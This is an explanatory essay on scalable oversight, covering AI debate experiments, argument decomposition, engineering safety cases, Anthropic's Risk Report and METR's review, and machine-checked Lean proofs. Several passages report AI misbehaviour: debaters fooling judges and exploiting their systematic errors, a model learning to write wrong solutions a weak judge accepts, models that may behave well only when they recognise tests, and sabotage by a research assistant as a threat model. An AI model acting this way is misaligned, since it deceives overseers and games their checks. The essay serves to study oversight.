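Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got similar results with AI debaters. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. AI judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time, respectively. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

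Khan and colleagues restrict their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to notice.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine kinds of task. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat answering without help only when the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped a little or not at all. Judges who could read the article did better than judges who saw a debate about it. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from debaters finding the right passage rather than exposing flaws in reasoning.

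Even with genuine quotations, some judges overlooked good arguments. Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly 25 debates that judges got wrong. In 38% of them, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge overlooked it. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. Honest debaters were also at fault in 46% of these debates, where they failed to use important evidence from the story.

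### Claims that the judge cannot look up

The largest recent test with human judges did not use quotations. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote ten pairs of statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated the 100 pairs, with three turns each and at most 100 words a turn.

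In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. One side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Anyone who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but a judge who doesn't, and who has promised not to look anything up, has only the two sides' assertions to go on.

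The study collected 507 human judgments. Each person chose a statement, took part in one debate or consultancy, and chose again. Some then discussed the question in a chat room.

| What the judges did | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
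| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Consulted a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

The first row gives the main result. Of the 92 people who only read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. If debate made no difference and switches in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, which made it more likely that one would look impressive by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.028, still below the customary limit of 0.05.

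However, that result shows only that the judges improved. They had started below 50%, and 53 right answers out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin, or than the 39 out of 80 that people who consulted an adviser got right.

The second and third rows give a better idea of the true effect, because the judges in those groups did exactly the same thing as the first group up to the end of the debate. Across all three groups, the 324 judges were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. Allowing for chance, the true figure after a debate is probably between 53% and 64%. The debates therefore helped by about ten percentage points instead of sixteen, and judges still chose the false statement about four times in ten.

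People's earlier beliefs made a large difference. Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked each person about the general topic, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the first group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people with a false general belief, still below half, and from 62% to 70% among those with a true one.

Consulting an adviser raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence was at least somewhat informative, since 74% of the judges who put theirs at 75 or more were right. Among Khan and colleagues' judges, 94% were right at the same threshold, probably because they could rely on real quotations.

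### Panels of judges

Combining several judges' decisions can reduce the effect of one judge's mistake. Carro and colleagues tested this by putting judges who had read about the same claim into groups of three and taking the majority's choice as the group's answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges got more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains had a corrected p-value of 0.028.

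This is close to what simple probability predicts. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. A panel of judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would need about 90 members for its majority to be right 95% of the time, if their mistakes are also independent.

Even 90 judges might not be enough, because people who read the same debate can fall for the same argument. If a misleading debate convinces 60% of its readers, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

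Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. It stayed at about 62% among people who talked to one another, and the small rise among those who talked to AI models could easily be due to chance. The discussions lasted at most ten minutes, and nobody brought in new evidence.

Discussion sometimes made panels of AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personalities, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Making three copies of one model reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

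Shared errors are especially dangerous if debaters can identify them and steer the dispute towards them. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues cite, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for statements assigned in advance, so the results describe how judges do on average, not how they would do against someone looking for their weaknesses.

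### When an AI judge should listen to a critic

The AI judges in the same study had mixed results. Most had learned many of the facts before reading the debates. After reading them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance.

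*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. The study examined whether debate could help an AI judge better decide which answers to reward in training. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge, so the critic could help only by pointing out something the judge had missed.

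Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when hearing from the solver alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just repeating it. Neither was true of the other pairs. One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. Because the two conditions always occurred together, and there were only five pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

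Checking is easiest when the critic supplies something like Heawood's map. For a program, that could be an input on which it fails.

### Advisers who may change their minds

Debaters who must defend a fixed answer can't admit that the other side is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a format that lets them do so, using 620 expert-level questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In one condition, the models debated. In the other, they looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer.

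After two models debated, weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. They were right 57.0% of the time when the models made their cases separately, without replying to each other, and 62.1% of the time after a cooperative discussion.

We can learn little about judges from the cooperative result, though, because the judge was almost unnecessary. The models nearly always ended up agreeing, and one of the judges accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the cooperative method.

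This is risky when both advisers settle on the wrong answer, because the judge sees no disagreement and so gets no warning. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". Their method also assumes the advisers are honest. With stronger judges, debate did about three percentage points better than cooperation, possibly because those judges could follow the arguments well enough to use them.

### Training debaters to win

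The AI debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win. Training could make critics better at finding flaws, but it could also make both sides better at fooling the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They rewarded the model only for the judge's approval and used the true answers only to measure progress.

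Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. When the model also learned to play the critic, and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic didn't collapse as training went on.

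The critic was not inherently more honest than the solver. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate because the judge too readily accepted long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which they acknowledge is too short to explain a subtle error. By the end of training, the critic hardly ever conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to.

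In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues separated finding an error from persuading the judge of it. They used the true answers to reward the model during training. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. So a critic may be able to tell that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that their judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for the model to learn from.

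The rules also made the critic's job harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A bad step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so a judge who accepted the criticism might still have to solve the problem. Judging only whether the named step was valid would have been much less work.

Training has also gone wrong with more elaborate rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained systems to play prover-estimator games. Despite the games' theoretical guarantees, the players settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful.

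### How long the debates were

None of these experiments tested long arguments. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words and Khan and colleagues' at most 900, while Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000. Carro and colleagues call their task "structurally simple", since it was hard only for people who didn't know the facts. The programs and mathematical solutions were more intricate, and a single mistake could ruin them, but a capable critic could still read each one in full.

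That means these debates can't show whether obfuscated arguments defeat judges, because the honest debater usually had everything needed to find the flaw.

Irving and colleagues had proposed narrowing the dispute to one small claim, but these debates didn't do that either. The judges read everything and ruled on the original question. Later rounds may add little in this format. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one, and when Elasky and colleagues removed the replies to the critic's opening statement, the successful judges gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time. The physics debates of 2019 and 2020 did narrow the dispute, but obfuscated arguments became a problem.

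A judge in a debate that narrows properly might do better than these figures suggest, because one step of a proof can be easier to judge than a question about a whole story. But a long argument may draw many objections, and the judge has to rule correctly on each one. Suppose critics raise ten mistaken objections to a sound argument, and the judge has an 88% chance of rejecting each, matching the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges. If the judge's errors are independent, the judge has only a 28% chance of rejecting all ten.

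## Splitting arguments in ordinary language into parts that can be checked

A judge can assess one step more easily than a whole dispute, but arguments are rarely written as separate steps. An engineer's report or a historian's book is continuous prose, so someone has to split it into parts before anyone can check them. The split may leave out what made a good argument persuasive, so that checkers reject it. It may also leave out the flaw in a bad argument, so that they accept it.

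### Proofs in numbered levels

Lamport's estimate that a third of mathematics papers contain errors comes from 51 reviews by George Bergman, a mathematician who read papers unusually carefully. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls getting lost in the details of his own proofs and losing track of what he had already proved. Programmers handle this kind of complexity by nesting small pieces inside larger ones, and he began to write proofs the same way.

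*How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (Lamport, 2011) demonstrates the method on a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that a function whose slope is positive everywhere in an interval is increasing there. Spivak picks two points in the interval, a and b, with a < b. By the Mean Value Theorem, the slope at some point between them equals the average slope, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). That slope is positive, and so is b − a, so f(b) is greater than f(a).

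In Lamport's style, slightly simplified, the proof looks like this:

1. It is enough to take any two points a < b in the interval and show that f(b) > f(a).
   - Reason: this is what "increasing" means.
2. Somewhere between a and b, the slope equals (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a).
   - 2.1. The function has a slope at every point from a to b. Reason: the theorem assumes this for the whole interval.
   - 2.2. The function has no breaks between a and b. Reason: 2.1, and an earlier theorem that a function with a slope everywhere has no breaks.
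   - 2.3. Step 2 follows. Reason: 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. The slope is positive everywhere between a and b.
   - Reason: the theorem assumes this too.
4. (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) is positive.
   - Reason: 2 and 3.
5. The theorem is true.
   - Reason: b − a is positive, so by 4, f(b) > f(a), and by 1 that is enough.

A reader in a hurry can read the five main steps and skip the rest.

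Rewriting the proof exposed several gaps. Spivak began by choosing two points, but his definition allows an interval with only one point or none, so there may not be two to choose. He also stopped at f(b) > f(a) without explaining why this proves the theorem. Lamport couldn't do that, because in his style the last step of every proof has to be the statement being proved. The Mean Value Theorem applies only to functions without breaks, and Spivak didn't mention the theorem, 36 pages earlier, that rules out breaks here. Lamport's first outline also left this out. He recommends imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every statement.

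A mathematician would fill these gaps without noticing them, so they are not serious flaws. Lamport's example of a real error comes from a proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem in a well-known topology textbook. He knew that the proof contained a mistake but could find it again only by writing the proof out in levels. Another mathematician tried the same exercise by hand and missed the mistake at first. He found it after several hours, while typing up his version for Lamport to read. Lamport concludes that structure makes it possible to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that a proof has none.

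These stories come from the inventor of the method, and they don't compare an outline with equally careful prose. The benefit may come mostly from having to give a reason for every statement.

The outline also takes up more room, about 40% more in Spivak's case. When Lamport and a co-author submitted a paper with very detailed proofs, one referee called the style very tedious. None of the first reviewers had read the proofs, so the editor found somebody who would. The new referee thought the style might be the only way to make long proofs both detailed and readable. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport says mathematicians listened to his talk more calmly than they had twenty years earlier, but still weren't ready to try the method.

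### Drawing the argument

An argument map is a drawing of an argument tree. To make one from a newspaper column, a reader finds the conclusion, breaks the text into single claims and draws a line from each claim to the one it supports. Premises that support a claim only when combined share a line, and separate reasons get their own lines. The reader then adds objections and any unstated assumptions.

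Simon Cullen and colleagues tested the effect of learning to do this in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018). Undergraduates spent twelve weeks mapping the arguments in passages from philosophy papers, with weekly individual feedback. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group's. That gain would put an average student ahead of about three quarters of the others. They also wrote better essays, according to markers who didn't know which group each student was in.

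However, Cullen and colleagues didn't assign students to the course at random, and a small class with weekly feedback might have improved their reasoning without maps. The test questions were only a paragraph long. The study is good evidence that mapping, taught intensively, improves reasoning about short arguments, but it didn't test whether critics find more flaws in a long argument when they have a map of it.

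Argument maps might help by making mistakes easier to locate. Charles Twardy, who taught with them at the University of Melbourne, reported in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (2004) that a map often showed exactly where a student had gone wrong, for example by treating a premise that works only together with another as a separate reason. In an essay, a word like "moreover" can obscure the same mistake.

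But two careful readers can draw different maps of the same text, because a mapmaker can make almost any argument valid by adding an assumption. If the only evidence that Ana's train runs on Sunday is that it ran on Saturday, the mapmaker can add "trains that run on Saturdays also run on Sundays". This is useful if Ana's friend assumed it, since a critic can then see the assumption and deny it. If the friend had some other reason, the critic will refute an assumption the friend never made.

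### Judges who see one piece

Whoever draws an argument map still has to read the whole text. Factored cognition goes further by proposing that a group of people could solve or judge a problem too big for any one of them if each worked on one small piece without seeing the rest. If this worked, the length of an argument would hardly matter, because more people could always share the checking.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tried this on claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert:

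1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film took a progressive view of gender relations.
2. The expert built an argument tree for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotations from the review.
3. A second expert acted as critic and added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Judges who hadn't read the review looked at one step without the others, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true given the support below it.
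5. The claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

At least four judges rated each step, and the larger trees had about four steps on average. Without seeing an argument, the judges guessed correctly on only 20 of 51 claims, so they weren't relying on what they already knew.

The results depended heavily on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. Under the most favourable rule, which Ought picked after seeing the data, the judges rejected 24 of 25 false claims but also 14 of 24 true ones. Under another rule that looks just as reasonable, they rejected 16 of the false claims and 12 of the true ones, which is only slightly better than chance.

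Judges gave very different estimates for the same step. Because every step had to pass, wrongly rejecting one was enough to make a true claim fail. But of the 12 true claims that failed under the second rule, 8 failed partly because the experts had made mistakes in building the trees.

### Faults between the parts

Ought also looked at why nine false claims had passed. In eight cases, the judges hadn't noticed that important evidence was missing. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that Ebert emphasised the film's politics, described the political controversy around it and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to prove the claim, but Ebert wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement.

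Lamport's rule about the last step is supposed to catch leaps like this, and Ought had a similar safeguard. Some judges saw only the main claim and its subclaims, and had to say whether the claim would follow if the subclaims were true. They still missed the leap. The critic couldn't point it out either, because critics could only quote the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought suggested letting critics make their own claims but hadn't tested this.

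In other cases, the evidence against a claim was too scattered to quote. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. Ebert had called the people in the film "kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers, but anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults. Critics could quote only 200 characters at a time from a review that might run to 5,000.

The evidence for a true claim can also be scattered through a text. Ebert's reviews sometimes made it obvious that a film was good without saying so in any single sentence. A judge who saw only three short quotations might reasonably reject the claim, even though a reader of the whole review would have no doubt. This happened with about half of the true claims that failed. Experts face a similar difficulty, on a larger scale, when they try to justify a judgement that rests on years of experience.

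A shift in a word's meaning is even harder to notice when different people check different parts. Suppose a hospital wants to show that its emergency power supply is safe. One engineer confirms that the generator is reliable, meaning that it starts 999 times out of 1,000. Another confirms that a reliable generator will get patients through a ten-hour power cut, but takes "reliable" to mean that it keeps running for ten hours. Both are right, but nobody has checked whether this generator runs for ten hours. Cross-examination can expose such a shift, but only if somebody sees both parts and thinks to ask. Defining the important words at the start also helps, if every checker uses the definitions.

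### Safety arguments in engineering

Engineers have been splitting long arguments for decades, because regulators in fields such as rail, nuclear power and military aviation often require an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some important property. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main safety claim at the top, more specific claims below it, and test results or analyses at the bottom. Separate boxes contain the assumptions.

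William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues collected fallacies from real safety arguments for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), hoping the list would help reviewers recognise them. The list doesn't measure what share of such fallacies reviewers catch. Few experiments have measured this, so much of the evidence comes from accidents.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, with an independent adviser involved. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He thought the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because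 it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

The case shows how an omission can survive a structured review, because checking every box in a diagram won't reveal a danger the diagram leaves out. But one disaster can't show how often reviewers fail, and the dangers were easier to see after the fire.

The AI company Anthropic uses the same kind of structure for part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in a section about the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions. The argument consists of eight numbered claims, some with numbered subclaims. The third claim is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely. It has four supporting subclaims:

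- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that Anthropic actually used is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' alignment suggest that it is unlikely.

None of the four subclaims is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the claim depends on how much support they give together. If each independently cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. If all four rested on the same observation, they would cut the odds only to a third. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Models that behave well only when they recognise a test could have made both the earlier experience and the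 current tests look reassuring. A reviewer who checks the subclaims one at a time could accept all of them without considering this overlap.

The seventh claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The equivalent claim failed for the Nimrod. Anthropic's seventh claim takes up about two pages, compared with twelve for the third. Two pages may be enough, but a reviewer can't test this claim by rereading the others and has to think of a danger they leave out.

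METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

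The third reviewer was Beth Barnes, who had helped describe the obfuscated arguments problem. In this case, though, the reviewers could accept the conclusion and still object that the argument didn't support it well enough, without having to find a hidden false step. Their reason for accepting it also matters in practice, because a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

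Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had made a similar complaint about another part of Anthropic's February report, concluding that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

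Numbering the claims in an argument makes it easier to say which one is weak, but it doesn't make it easy to check a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is still early, and that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while the evidence consists of opaque judgement. On this view, splitting an argument into a detailed tree of claims may only move that judgement from the conclusion to the lowest-level claims.

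*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, is open about this difficulty. It sets out how a developer might one day argue that an AI research assistant won't sabotage its work:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while people are using it.
4. An occasional dishonest answer can't do unacceptable harm in this setting.

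This argument is conjunctive, meaning that it holds only if every part of it does. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make it convincingly yet, and they published it partly to show which evidence is missing. They also suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests of the system's behaviour, so that the whole case could still hold if one of them is flawed.

### Accepting only what passes a check

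None of these methods specifies how many parts a reader should check before accepting the whole. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a rule for people deciding whether to believe an AI system. The person asks for details and checks them. A check counts as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim, whatever the AI system says, so a convincing explanation is not evidence by itself. The person accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

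If a false claim passes each check with probability at most p, whatever happened in the earlier checks, it passes n checks in a row with probability at most pⁿ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser checking a schedule for conflicts. The organiser picks one of its requirements at random, such as that a certain speaker is never in two rooms at once, and compares it with the records.

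If a schedule violates one of 50 requirements, checking one requirement at random misses the problem 98% of the time, so the organiser needs about 150 random checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5%. It would be quicker to check all 50 requirements once. If the organiser also misreads the records in 1% of checks, a schedule that meets every requirement has about a 22% chance of passing all 150. But if every bad schedule violated at least 10 of the 50 requirements, 14 checks would be enough, and a schedule that meets every requirement would pass 87% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule limits the risk of accepting a false claim even when people make mistakes, but each extra check makes a true claim more likely to be rejected.

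Some subjects allow much better checks. To check whether an AI system has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can multiply its answer by a random column of zeros and ones, then see whether multiplying the same column by the second original table and then by the first gives the same result. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time, wherever the mistake is, so it passes five independent tests at most one time in 32. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, each test takes about 30,000 multiplications, compared with a million for the full calculation.

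Ordinary arguments don't come with tests like this. A lawyer may think a certain question would probably expose a lying witness, but nobody can say how often it would. Zhang and colleagues leave users of their rule to supply the limits, and they exclude statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Their experiments used a second AI system in place of the person. Answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of systems but not others.

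The guarantee also covers only the requirements on the list. If the organiser forgot to require enough time for speakers to walk between buildings, a schedule that leaves a speaker too little time can still pass every check.

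## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave unchecked

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument, so the number of steps hardly matters. The author has to supply a formal proof, written in a language so exact that a program can decide whether each step is allowed. Programs that help people write and check such proofs are called proof assistants. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving software correct.

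### How a proof assistant works

Lamport's imaginary child asks "Why?" after every statement, and the author of an ordinary proof stops answering once a trained reader would be satisfied. In a formal proof, the answers continue until they reach a fixed list of rules and axioms. Suppose the claim is that if "A and B" is true, then so is "B and A":

1. Assume "A and B".
2. Conclude B. Rule: from "X and Y", conclude Y.
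3. Conclude A. Rule: from "X and Y", conclude X.
4. Conclude "B and A". Rule: from X and Y separately, conclude "X and Y".

A program can check a formal proof by comparing each line with its rule, without any information about what the symbols mean. If the author leaves out a needed step, some later line won't match any rule, and the program rejects the proof.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that every proof has to pass the kernel before it counts. People can therefore find a proof however they like, including by asking an AI system, and mistakes elsewhere in Lean do no harm as long as the kernel is right. They also don't have to start from the axioms each time, because they can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

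### From stacked oranges to Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that nobody can pack equal balls more densely than grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998. According to Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, they checked 23,000 separate cases by computer as part of the proof.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it and were too exhausted to continue. The journal published it anyway. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he started a project to formalize the whole proof, using proof assistants older than Lean. The project finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) writes that it took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

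Few mathematicians were willing to put in the effort that formal proof requires. Georges Gonthier had produced a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2004, and Buzzard recalls very little reaction to it from other mathematicians. Formal proofs are also much longer than ordinary written ones. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026), and a reader who commented on that post reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about simple model computers.

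AI systems now do most of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its AI had written in 11 days. One person working at the pace of the Kepler project would have needed 520 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's speed, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. People cut one AI-written proof, about packing balls in 24 dimensions, from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

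### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. He had tried to get a readable version from Claude, but the attempts produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. He kept them private because he didn't want to publish a "massive unreadable travesty". Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, adds that the code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and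 no comments.

The kind of refereeing that caught the gap in Wiles's proof was impossible here. Katz could ask Wiles about any line he couldn't follow, but Alpöge wrote that he hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. Even so, within a day the communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing full confidence that the proof is correct.

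They organised the statement around four questions from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena. He had posted them nine days earlier for anyone faced with an AI-written Lean proof:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
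4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

### Does the statement mean what it should?

Someone still has to read the statement that the 17 million lines prove, even though nobody has to read the lines themselves. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it.

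A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because then a proof exists. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately introduced one into a Lean statement of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. So 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and if the statement only requires the difference to be 0, the primes 3 and 3 work for 20 and every other even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement is true as written.

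There was unusually good reason to trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. It was also written well before there was a proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) describes the project it came from.

Other theorems are much harder to state. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, and the company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of it. Anyone who wants to know what Axiom proved has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is good evidence against some mistakes,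 because if a group on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false. But it is no evidence against a slip like the one in the Goldbach example.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state its main theorem. Buzzard found this in around 38 of the 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code always included the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

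### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Compiling a formal proof mostly requires a big enough computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and got identical results. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded no errors in any of the proof's 175,187 files.

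Code can compile and still prove something other than the intended theorem. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could define a new function, name it after Riemann's, and prove an easy fact about it. A critic who checks claims one at a time will miss this shift of meaning. An author could also add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line.

A program called *Comparator* guards against both. The user writes a short file that states the theorem using only trusted definitions. *Comparator* then checks that everything the statement refers to is the same in the author's code, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. *Comparator* and a second tool both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the one in Mathlib. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

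### Could the proof exploit a bug?

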